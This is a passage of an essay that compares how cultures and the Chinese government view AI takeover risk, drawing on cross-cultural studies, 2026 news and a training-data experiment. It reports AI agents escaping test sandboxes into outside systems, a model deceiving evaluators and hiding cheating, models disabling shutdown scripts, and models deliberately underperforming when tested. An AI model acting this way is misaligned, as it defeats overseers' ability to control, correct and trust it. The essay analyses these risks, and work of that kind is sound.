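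Seeing machines as humanlike differs somewhat from techno-animism, because people can treat a machine as a kind of person without believing that objects have spirits. In the first study, the East Asian students attributed more consciousness to robots, but the two groups did not differ significantly in animistic beliefs. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports that Chinese participants rated a service robot as more humanlike and warmer than Americans did, though no more competent, and attributes the difference to Chinese animism. The Canadian result gives some reason to doubt that explanation, although animism may still matter more in East Asia itself.

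The Canadian students also give a first hint of how such attitudes change in immigrant families. East Asian students born in Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot's company less than those born elsewhere (2.56 against 2.83). That difference is roughly half the gap between students of East Asian and European descent. Growing up in Canada therefore seems to affect these expectations, though students who moved recently may expect to enjoy it more because they are lonelier. All the students were also rating an imagined conversation, and people often misjudge what they will enjoy.

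### Taking a machine's money

Behaviour is harder to fake than a stated preference, particularly when money is involved. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, recruited 600 people in Japan to play one of two games against either a person or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. One game, the Trust game, works like this:

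1. The first player can stop at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player and continue.
2. If the game continues, the second player chooses between 70 points each, and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.
3. The researchers convert the points into money.

When the first player had trusted them, 75% of Americans shared fairly with a person but only 34% with an AI. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time and each can gain by betraying the other. Americans cooperated with people 49% of the time and with AI 36% of the time, while Japanese players cooperated about 41% of the time with either.

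Japanese players who took advantage of a cooperative AI also felt guiltier about it, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

This is probably the best evidence in these studies for a real difference between Japan and a Western country. It also went against the researchers' prediction, since they had expected Japanese players to exploit AI too, though perhaps less than Americans. But their conclusion that Japanese players don't exploit AI is a little strong. Japanese players shared less often with the AI in the Trust game, and a larger sample might show that the gap is real. The researchers also treated culture as country of residence, so we can't tell from the games which part of Japanese life makes the difference.

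### What comparisons of two countries leave open

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, propose three explanations for why Asians might accept machines more readily: history, religion and exposure to technology. They acknowledge that the findings conflict and that there may be no easy answer to whether Eastern cultures like machines more. Comparing two countries can't show which explanation is right, however many people take part, because any difference between the countries is compatible with all three. Japan and the United States, for example, differ in religion, but also in crime, employment, television, age and many other ways.

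Comparing regions within one country would be more informative than comparing countries. Yam and colleagues cite research in China which found that people in areas with a history of growing rice, a crop that requires neighbours to cooperate, still think differently from people in wheat-growing areas. Researchers could compare attitudes to AI in a similar way, among participants who share a government, a written language and most of their news.

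Many of the studies also use convenience samples, such as students, university staff and people who take online surveys for small payments, and the bias in these samples may differ between countries.

Attitudes to robots are also a poor measure of attitudes to AI. When the questionnaire mentioned robots, one professor in Osaka may have pictured a laboratory arm and another Astro Boy. MacDorman and colleagues found that people who knew nothing about robots felt warmer toward them than people who knew something about them, perhaps because the first group was thinking of fictional robots. Diana and colleagues found no relation in either country between people's attitudes to robots on the questionnaire and their reactions to pictures of virtual characters. If attitudes to robots don't carry over to characters on a screen, they are unlikely to predict much about attitudes to an AI agent that has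 no face.

### Closeness is not a forecast

None of these researchers asked participants how likely they thought an AI takeover was, and someone could want closeness to AI and still think a takeover likely. Karpus and colleagues' games illustrate this on a small scale. Japanese players were no more confident than Americans that their AI partner would cooperate (57% expected it to, against 63%), yet they treated it better.

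Similarly, European Americans who think it very important to control AI may expect it to do what they tell it, like any other tool, without fearing that it will take over the world.

Wanting to connect with AI could even raise the risk of a takeover, as it does in Satoshi Hase's *Beatless*, if people who like autonomous AI let it make more decisions.

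## What Chinese officials and developers say about losing control of AI

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A United Nations scientific panel reviewed the incident in September. According to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report from the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电, the OpenAI system deceived its evaluators and tried to hide its cheating.

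Many people in the American AI industry took this as a warning. Cowhig (2026), a translator who collected Chinese and American coverage, quotes a *New York Times* report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that month asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. In early September, three researchers at Anthropic said that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity within the decade. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown and predicted that without one a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months.

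### The replies from China

Two days later a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei's essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that the essay also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-run *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The anger was at least partly about the chips, though commentators have often quoted only the word "fearmongering", as though Guo had dismissed the dangers of AI.

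Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that it does not mention human extinction. Chen's top concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, and his second was cyberattacks that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen runs the country's main civilian intelligence agency, so he would probably put spying and unrest near the top of any list of risks. The essay is therefore good evidence of his ministry's priorities but weaker evidence of the whole government's.

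The third reply came from outside government. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo, describes doomsday warnings as remote and "distinctly Western" to many people in China. Part of its explanation is the familiar claim that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature and not as a destructive force. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) makes the more modest claim that policymakers in China largely see AI as powerful but governable.

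Taken alone, these replies would support the East-West contrast rather well.

### Three versions of a framework

On the day Guo spoke of fearmongering, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a document about AI escaping human control. TC260 writes many of the country's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and each version treats loss of control more concretely than the last.

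- **Version 1.0 (2024).** The drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. China Media Project (2024) noticed at the time that the risks included AI attempting to seize control from humans.
- **Version 2.0 (2025).** According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. They also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. An appendix calls for a control system "to ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority".
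- **Version 3.0 (2026).** The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that already learn, optimise and improve themselves in a self-accelerating way. It asks for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

The 2024 scenario reads almost like a novel, or like Zhao Tingyang's warnings about machines that become self-aware. The 2026 version also has a box on what models have already done. Some resisted shutdown by editing or disabling the shutdown script so they could continue their task. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done. Others broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and got into real outside systems.

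TC260 explains this behaviour without referring to resentment or self-awareness. It writes that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get past safeguards. It later says that an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to carry out a cyberattack by itself. This explanation, written for Chinese companies and regulators, is very close to instrumental convergence.

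The framework isn't law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar who discussed version 3.0 on the state television programme *News 1+1*, compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. He said it now lists agents as a separate risk because their actions online can affect the physical world. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that TC260 turned version 1.0 into a draft plan for technical standards within four months, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. They also warn against reading too much into any one item. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and political content has driven most of China's binding rules on AI so far. Version 3.0 still lists promoting innovation as the first priority.

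Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for domestic use. TC260 released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week, when it could have waited a few days for the United Nations General Assembly. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event, in Jinan. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the English text of version 3.0 as a sign that it is aimed at Western readers, but both earlier versions also had official English translations.

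### What "control" means to the party

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He repeated the point to President Trump in September.

Chinese officials have long said that AI should be "controllable", but they can mean several things by it, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* therefore treats Xi's use of another word, *shikong* ("loss of control"), as more notable, because it probably refers to AI systems themselves going wrong. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had raised a similar concern in 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI must not become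 "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

Sheehan and Singer suggest that the party fears AI escaping human control, and therefore the party's control. The two fears would usually lead to the same precautions. But the precautions could differ if an AI system helped the party govern more tightly, because officials might see no loss of control even though the people the party governs had lost much of theirs.

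### Chinese scientists and companies

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have warned about extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed two of the best-known Western statements on the subject. Both men help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China set up in 2025 as its counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

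The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international agreement to halt the race towards superintelligence. It collected these quotations to show that China might cooperate, so it had no reason to look for Chinese scientists who think the danger is exaggerated. The quotations show that some leading Chinese scientists are worried, but not that this worry is typical among them.

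Other experts accept the danger but give it lower priority. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the think tank ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to arise soon.

Developers have begun to raise problems in their own products. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek warns in a recent paper, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". This is a modest claim that an engineer could make about any unreliable software. But Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, so it concerns the products they most want to sell.

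In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also got past the limits of a test by bypassing its sandbox, an isolated environment in which researchers can run a system safely. The Straits Times says the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Both could be right if the company was using the institute's software. Neither reports that Kimi K3 broke into anyone else's systems, so this was a smaller failure than OpenAI's, which came only a month earlier.

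### Culture, rivalry or being behind

There are three common explanations for the official attitude. The cultural one is that the idea of a hostile machine doesn't come naturally to Chinese people, including officials. Another is that officials distrust the warnings because they come from American companies that want to keep China behind. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, offered the third when he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that worries American developers. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too.

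The explanations overlap, and more than one can be true. But they make different predictions:

| Question | Culture | Rivalry | Being behind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do official texts describe AI escaping human control? | Rarely | They can, if nobody uses the danger against China | Vaguely at first, then in more detail | Yes, in more detail each year |
| Does the reply depend on what the person giving the warning wants from China? | No | Yes | No | Apparently yes |
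| Do leading Chinese scientists warn of extinction? | Rarely | No clear prediction | Mostly once Chinese models are near the front | Some have since at least 2023 |
| How high do officials rank the danger? | Low, and it stays low | Below threats from American technology | Low for now, but rising | Fairly low, but rising |

Culture is the weakest explanation. Chinese officials would be unlikely to include AI escaping control in three successive frameworks, and tell their own companies to prepare for it, if the idea were foreign to them. TC260 quite possibly borrowed the idea from international discussions for the 2024 version, but the 2026 version relies on reported incidents, which people can accept whatever their philosophy. Chen's emphasis on social stability does look distinctively Chinese, but the ruling party's interest in staying in power explains it more directly.

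The American government's reaction is also a problem for the cultural explanation. The day before Guo's remark, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, pointed out that the United States was leading China, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If Western culture, including films like *The Terminator*, made people fear a takeover, one would expect it to have had some effect on the American president.

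Only the rivalry explanation predicts that the response will depend on who is asking, so this prediction is the most useful one. On 10 September the *Global Times* reported the Anthropic researchers' warnings under a headline about doomsday, and Cowhig's translation of the report contains no hostile comment. Three days later the same newspaper attacked Amodei. Both he and the researchers had described a danger, but he had also asked for chip restrictions. The comparison is imperfect because the first article was a news report and the second was an editorial, where opinion is expected. Still, the editorial attacked what the newspaper called "containment provisions", and Guo's words about confrontation also fit the rivalry explanation.

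Rivalry also makes cooperation harder. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asks what China is supposed to think when the United States asks it to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI systems but denies it the chips to build them. American officials could reply that the chips would make Chinese systems more dangerous. Each side's position is reasonable given its distrust of the other, so an argument about chips can easily stop them from discussing a danger that both have written about.

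Xu's explanation accounts for why a Chinese think tank ranked loss of control fairly low in a general report on AI safety, since the think tank's own reason was that the danger was not close. Rivalry doesn't explain that ranking. Xu's explanation also fits the way the frameworks have become more detailed. But the 2026 box on misbehaving models cites reports from across the industry, and the best-known escape involved an American model, so TC260 evidently took the problem seriously without waiting for a Chinese model to break into a company.

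The gap may also be smaller than Xu implies, given how soon Kimi K3 followed OpenAI's agents. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Xu's suggested remedy, to speed up until the risks can be felt, also suits a company that sells AI chips.

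So rivalry best explains the tone of the September replies, and China's lag in AI best explains why the danger ranks low. If Xu is right, official concern should grow quickly as Chinese models catch up, and Chinese developers should start to issue warnings like Anthropic's. If official concern stays low after a serious escape by a Chinese AI agent, the cultural explanation would be worth reconsidering.

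### The power to pull the plug

The two sides differ more clearly over the remedy. Amodei wants developers to slow down before their systems become too capable to manage, and Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. The Chinese government has proposed no such monitors and relies mostly on its power to step in. If a system went rogue, Beijing might cut the power, black out the internet and arrest the people responsible, according to the opening of Kuo's report.

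Version 2.0 of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say users should keep the final decision. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, says that under version 3.0 companies should assess themselves, outside bodies should check the results and regulators should carry out spot checks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) connects loss of control with China's existing emergency planning. It defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top tier of the national plan for natural disasters.

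After riots in 2009, the Chinese government cut off most internet access in the region of Xinjiang for about ten months. Few democracies could do this, and such a shutdown might work very well against an agent running on servers inside China. Developers also have a personal reason to be careful. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Hengesbaugh guesses that people whose agent escaped a sandbox and hacked a Chinese government agency would not fare well.

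But a shutdown needs someone to notice that something is wrong. The OpenAI agents spent days inside another company's servers, and TC260's own examples include models that hide their abilities from evaluators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, told the state broadcaster that routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards still urgently needed work. Harsh punishment could also make detection harder, because an engineer who expects to go to prison over an escaped agent has a strong reason not to report it.

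A system could also interfere with the switch. TC260 describes models that disabled the script meant to stop them. The one-click control would have failed in those cases, but people could easily have cut the power. That fallback depends on the system staying on machines that people can find.

The government's power also stops at the border, which is the most serious weakness. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This can help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the OpenAI intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But TC260 concedes that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can repair every copy at once. A blackout in China would not stop a copy running in Brazil or Germany, or an American system that had escaped.

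The government would need help from abroad in those cases. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Thorbecke points out that such lines have failed before. When the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, Beijing declined the call. The channel would also be used only after something had gone wrong.

Shutting AI down also becomes more disruptive every year. China's AI+ plan aims to put AI throughout the economy, society and government, so a later shutdown would cut off more services. Zhao Tingyang saw the same problem with his self-destruct mechanism. Rivalry is another deterrent, since a government that shut down its best systems alone would expect its competitor to pull ahead. A passive loss of control may also never produce an emergency that calls for a shutdown, and the officials who could order one may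 be relying on the same systems for advice about whether to do it.

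## Whether a Western origin counts against takeover scenarios

Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) argue in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* that "there is no real menace by robots" because the fear of them comes from culture and religion. They trace the fear to the Bible, in which God punishes people who try to be godlike, and to the Industrial Revolution, when English workers smashed weaving machines and the state executed some of them. They say Japan had no religious rule against trying to be godlike and grew richer as it industrialised.

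Written out in full, the argument from cultural contingency has four steps:

1. Takeover scenarios are widespread in the West because of its religion, industrial history, business culture and films.
2. These influences would have made the scenarios widespread whether or not a takeover was likely.
3. So the fact that many people find a takeover plausible is no evidence that it is likely.
4. So a takeover is unlikely.

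In the best-known version, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang compares this AI to a technology start-up, which grows as fast as it can, destroys its competitors and ignores the damage. He writes that technologists "have unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thinks their warnings are probably sincere rather than a ploy to distract the public, because Mark Zuckerberg would gain from such a ploy too, yet was fairly complacent about AI. But he adds that sincere fears don't have to "reflect a real threat".

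Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, supports only the first step. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world in popular books on robotics: people feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. In the modern version, people upload their minds into machines and live forever. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) says this religious background deserves public debate whether or not the predictions are accurate. The writers Geraci studies are mostly hopeful. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected manufacturers to stop making antisocial software because it would sell poorly. If a religious origin discredited the fear of AI, it would discredit this hope too.

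In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui (2023) blames fear of an AI takeover on the biblical idea that history is heading towards a final end. He points out that trains and cars once caused great fear too, and that few people now worry they will slip out of our control. But he also argues that today's AI differs from older machines because it uses feedback to correct itself. This difference could explain why people who are relaxed about cars still worry about AI.

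The Japanese scrolls of vengeful tools and the Chinese regulators' reports of models that resist shutdown make the first step look weak. Even if the first three steps were true, the fourth wouldn't follow, because a belief can be true even when one of the reasons for it is bad.

### When an origin matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accused Chiang of something close to it in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander parodied the method by arguing that star physicists imagine stars that suck up everything around them because the physicists themselves suck up money that should go to the humanities. Black holes exist whatever the physicists' motives. Similarly, Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, but Hollywood's scandals have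 no bearing on the climate.

Alexander also pointed out that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that the technology industry took it up later. This is a good answer to the claim that the fear came from Silicon Valley, but not to the claim that it is Western.

Chiang's more relevant argument is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a kind genie, or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems. This is a fair challenge wherever the idea came from. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to answer it. One of Alexander's readers replied that a mathematician who cared only about theorems would want to use everyone's atoms to enlarge its brain. Thorstad disputes whether real systems would be so single-minded. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes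 Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later argued that the idea of programs designing ever better versions of themselves looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions.

A belief's origin matters when the belief has no other support. Suppose someone expects robots to revolt only because they revolt in films, and then learns that screenwriters choose revolts because they make exciting plots. That person has lost their only reason for the belief and should go back to whatever they would have thought without the films, but they haven't gained a reason to think robots are safe.

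Origins also affect how much weight expert agreement deserves. Jill Lepore told Scientific American that technology leaders want to read Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, and never read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. If a hundred engineers find a scenario plausible partly because they read the same dozen novels as teenagers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view independently.

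A third case is a premise that feels too obvious to check. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, describes how Western thinkers used intelligence to justify power. Aristotle held that people with more reason should rule those with less, and European colonisers later used much the same argument to justify taking other people's land. Cave suggests that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fears of superintelligence. People who have absorbed this idea may assume too quickly that a cleverer machine would end up in charge. Supporters of the takeover argument should therefore explain how a system would turn intelligence into power, since power also depends on money, machinery and human cooperation. But their argument is about what a cleverer machine could do, whereas Aristotle's was about who deserves to rule, so theirs could be right even if his was wrong. Cave also says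 that the ugly history of intelligence testing doesn't discredit the whole science of measuring intelligence.

### A small example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Someone might start by giving a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI takeover is a serious danger. These numbers are invented to show the method.

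| Evidence | Chance if the danger is serious | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover stories are popular | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| AI systems resist shutdown in tests | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Both | – | – | 3 | 25% |

If the critics are right, takeover stories would be just as popular if AI were safe, because people would still enjoy them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the stories' popularity doesn't change the probability of a takeover. The shutdown tests affect that probability equally whether or not the stories are popular.

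Now suppose someone had wrongly treated the stories' popularity as evidence as strong as the shutdown tests, giving each a ratio of 3. Together, the two would have raised their estimate from 10% to 50%. When they learn the cultural explanation for the popularity, they should drop to 25%, which is what the tests alone support. Barthelmess and Furbach would have them drop nearly to zero.

The ratio for popularity may be slightly above 1, because researchers are more likely to notice and write about a danger if it is real, and novelists then read the researchers. If takeover stories had a 90% chance of becoming popular when the danger is real and a 75% chance when it isn't, their popularity would raise the probability of the danger from 10% to about 12%. This could apply to stories from the 2020s, but hardly to *R.U.R.*, which Čapek wrote before electronic computers existed.

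The same reasoning applies to cultures that are calm about AI or love robots. Song gives the belief that humans are not above nature as one reason for Chinese calm. If that belief would keep people calm whether or not AI was dangerous, their calm is no evidence that AI is safe.

### Galton's problem

A defender of takeover scenarios might reply that rebellion stories turn up in too many countries to all be accidents of Western history. But this assumes that the countries came up with the stories separately.

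In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, meant to show that certain customs occur together. In the discussion, the scientist Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If ten peoples copied a custom from one neighbour, or inherited it from the same ancestors, a researcher who treated them as ten cases would count one event ten times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

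Galton is also an example of why an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. He invented the term "eugenics" and wanted to discourage poor people from having children because he thought they were less intelligent, but his objection to Tylor is still correct.

The objection considerably weakens the evidence from stories about AI. Robot rebellions appear in stories from Czechoslovakia, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, China and India, but these are not six independent examples. Within four years of its writing, *R.U.R.* had reached theatres in New York and Tokyo and inspired a Soviet adaptation. MOSS in *The Wandering Earth* has HAL's red eye, *Enthiran* borrows from Hollywood, and Chen Qiufan says that his generation of Chinese novelists began by imitating Western ones.

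Older stories are more likely to have arisen independently. In the Digital Earth interview, Dihal mentions Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth who threw boulders at pirates to protect Crete, and an Indian legend of silver robots that guarded the Buddha's remains. Both are about armed machines that do their jobs. In the Jewish legend of the Golem, a rabbi in Prague makes a man of clay to protect his community and has to switch it off every Sabbath. Once he forgets, and in most versions it begins to turn into a monster. This is a kind of rebellion, but Čapek also lived in Prague, so the Golem and *R.U.R.* may not be separate cases. The Japanese scrolls remain the best independent example. The idea of a made thing turning on its owner has probably arisen independently more than once, but far fewer times than a list of countries suggests. Even if it had arisen many times, that would only show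 that the idea comes easily to people.

The objection also weakens the case that Eastern cultures are friendlier to AI. China, Korea and Japan share Buddhism and much of Confucianism, and have long borrowed from one another, so calm publics in all three are not three independent pieces of evidence that some Asian philosophy makes people calm. Audiences anywhere could also pick up from Western cinema the idea that Asians get on with machines. Schneider and Yu describe *The Creator* (2023), a film by a British director in which America hunts down AI systems while a united "New Asia" shelters them.

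Expert warnings can also have a common source. American AI employees who called for a slowdown in 2026 and the Chinese officials who wrote version 3.0 of the safety framework were reacting to some of the same incidents, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent discoveries. But those incidents did happen, whereas two film industries can share a plot that has no basis in fact.

### What gets attention and what people believe

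Many critics of takeover scenarios are mainly objecting to how much attention they receive. Aditya Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, don't try to show that a takeover is impossible. They argue that researchers in rich countries set the agenda, and that with limited funding this decides which problems anyone studies. They borrow from the risk scholar Karin Kuhlemann the idea that some catastrophes are "sexy". People can easily picture them, they strike suddenly, they involve impressive technology, and it is obvious which experts should study them. A superintelligence fits this description well. The dangers that Singh and Vale want people to notice fit it badly:

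- Armies test and use autonomous weapons in poorer countries, such as Libya.
- Automation in rich countries may take away the factory and call-centre work that poorer countries depend on.
- Mining for AI hardware and the electronic waste it leaves behind damage places with weak environmental protection.

Mindplex's *The West is Afraid of Robots* makes the same complaint more bitterly. Written from Addis Ababa, it calls these fears "Western existential fabulism" and says Ethiopians are wondering whether the water will run today or whether a drone will miss them. Other critics think talk of an imminent takeover benefits technology companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the industry, for the view that such talk diverts regulators from the power these companies already have. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*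 adds that it lets the people who build AI present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that would justify a lot of investment and little regulation.

These complaints could be entirely right even if a takeover were likely, just as astronomers could spend too much time on asteroids and still be right about them. People who believe in a takeover only because of their culture should become less confident. If their culture only makes them hear about it more often, they should look for other dangers that nobody has examined, and keep their estimate of this one until the evidence changes.

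The two kinds are connected, though, because people find evidence where they look for it. A laboratory that worries about rebellion will test whether a model resists being switched off, but it may never test whether people who use the model for five years can still do their jobs without it. The shutdown results would be real, but after a few years there would be much more evidence about rebellion than about dependence, and a reader might wrongly conclude that rebellion is more likely.

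Singh and Vale don't measure how much money or research takeover scenarios have drawn away from other problems, and attention to one danger of AI may also increase attention to the others. Their best point is that harm depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the danger itself. This also gives poorer countries a reason to worry about loss of control, since they would have less money and weaker institutions to help them recover. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) urge these countries to pay attention to the most powerful systems in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which makes it hard to treat this as a concern only for the rich.

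### Stories in the training data

The popularity of takeover stories can't make a takeover likely unless the stories change how AI systems behave, which they might. Language models learn partly from text about AI systems that lie, scheme and seize power. When developers tell a model that it is an AI assistant, it could draw on this text to work out how an AI assistant acts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small language models from scratch:

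1. The first learned from ordinary web text, about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The second learned from the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, including mentions of hostile characters such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training text.
3. The third learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly. They included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.
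4. The fourth learned from ordinary text plus the same amount of invented documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, told it that it was an AI, and offered it two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

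| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but the bad examples had only a modest effect. They raised the rate by six points on the situations they covered and did not raise it elsewhere. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had little overall preference. The good examples had a far larger effect, which extended to situations they hadn't covered.

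Developers normally train a raw model further to turn it into a helpful assistant. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model that had read the extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. They suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted. The model trained on the good examples kept its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

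The experiment doesn't show that *The Terminator* makes AI dangerous. The filter removed news and safety research along with fiction, so the results can't show which of them mattered. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than carrying out a plan. Safety researchers may be as responsible as Hollywood, since they write in great detail about how an AI could deceive its makers.

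If the effect holds in larger models, a Western story could help cause the behaviour it describes, and its popularity would be a small reason to expect trouble. The Bayes example treated the popular stories and the shutdown tests as separate evidence, which would no longer be quite right, because the stories might have influenced the test results. The results would still be evidence of danger, since a model that learned to resist shutdown from stories about HAL still resists it. But developers could change the training data, a remedy they wouldn't have if the resistance came from instrumental convergence.

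Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, so avoiding the subject of takeover doesn't seem to be the best version of that remedy. In many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful action, gives reasons against it and rejects it. A cheerful story about a robot friend who is never tempted might work less well.

Tice and colleagues trained their models only in English, so they couldn't test whether other cultures' stories have a different effect. Researchers could test this by training matched models on Japanese or Chinese text and giving them the same scenarios in translation. The training text would have to cover the whole tradition, including Tezuka's Blue Knight as well as *Doraemon*.

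## Scenarios that other traditions would add

Anyone following the critics' advice to look for neglected dangers needs a way to tell a new scenario from an old one with new characters. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, sorts futures by how many rule and for whose benefit, the two questions Aristotle asked about constitutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses six features, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or many cause it. Neither classification includes whether people agreed to what happened, although this separates several non-Western scenarios from the usual one.

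Four questions are enough to sort the scenarios into types:

1. Who holds decisive power at the end: AI systems, people in general, or a few people?
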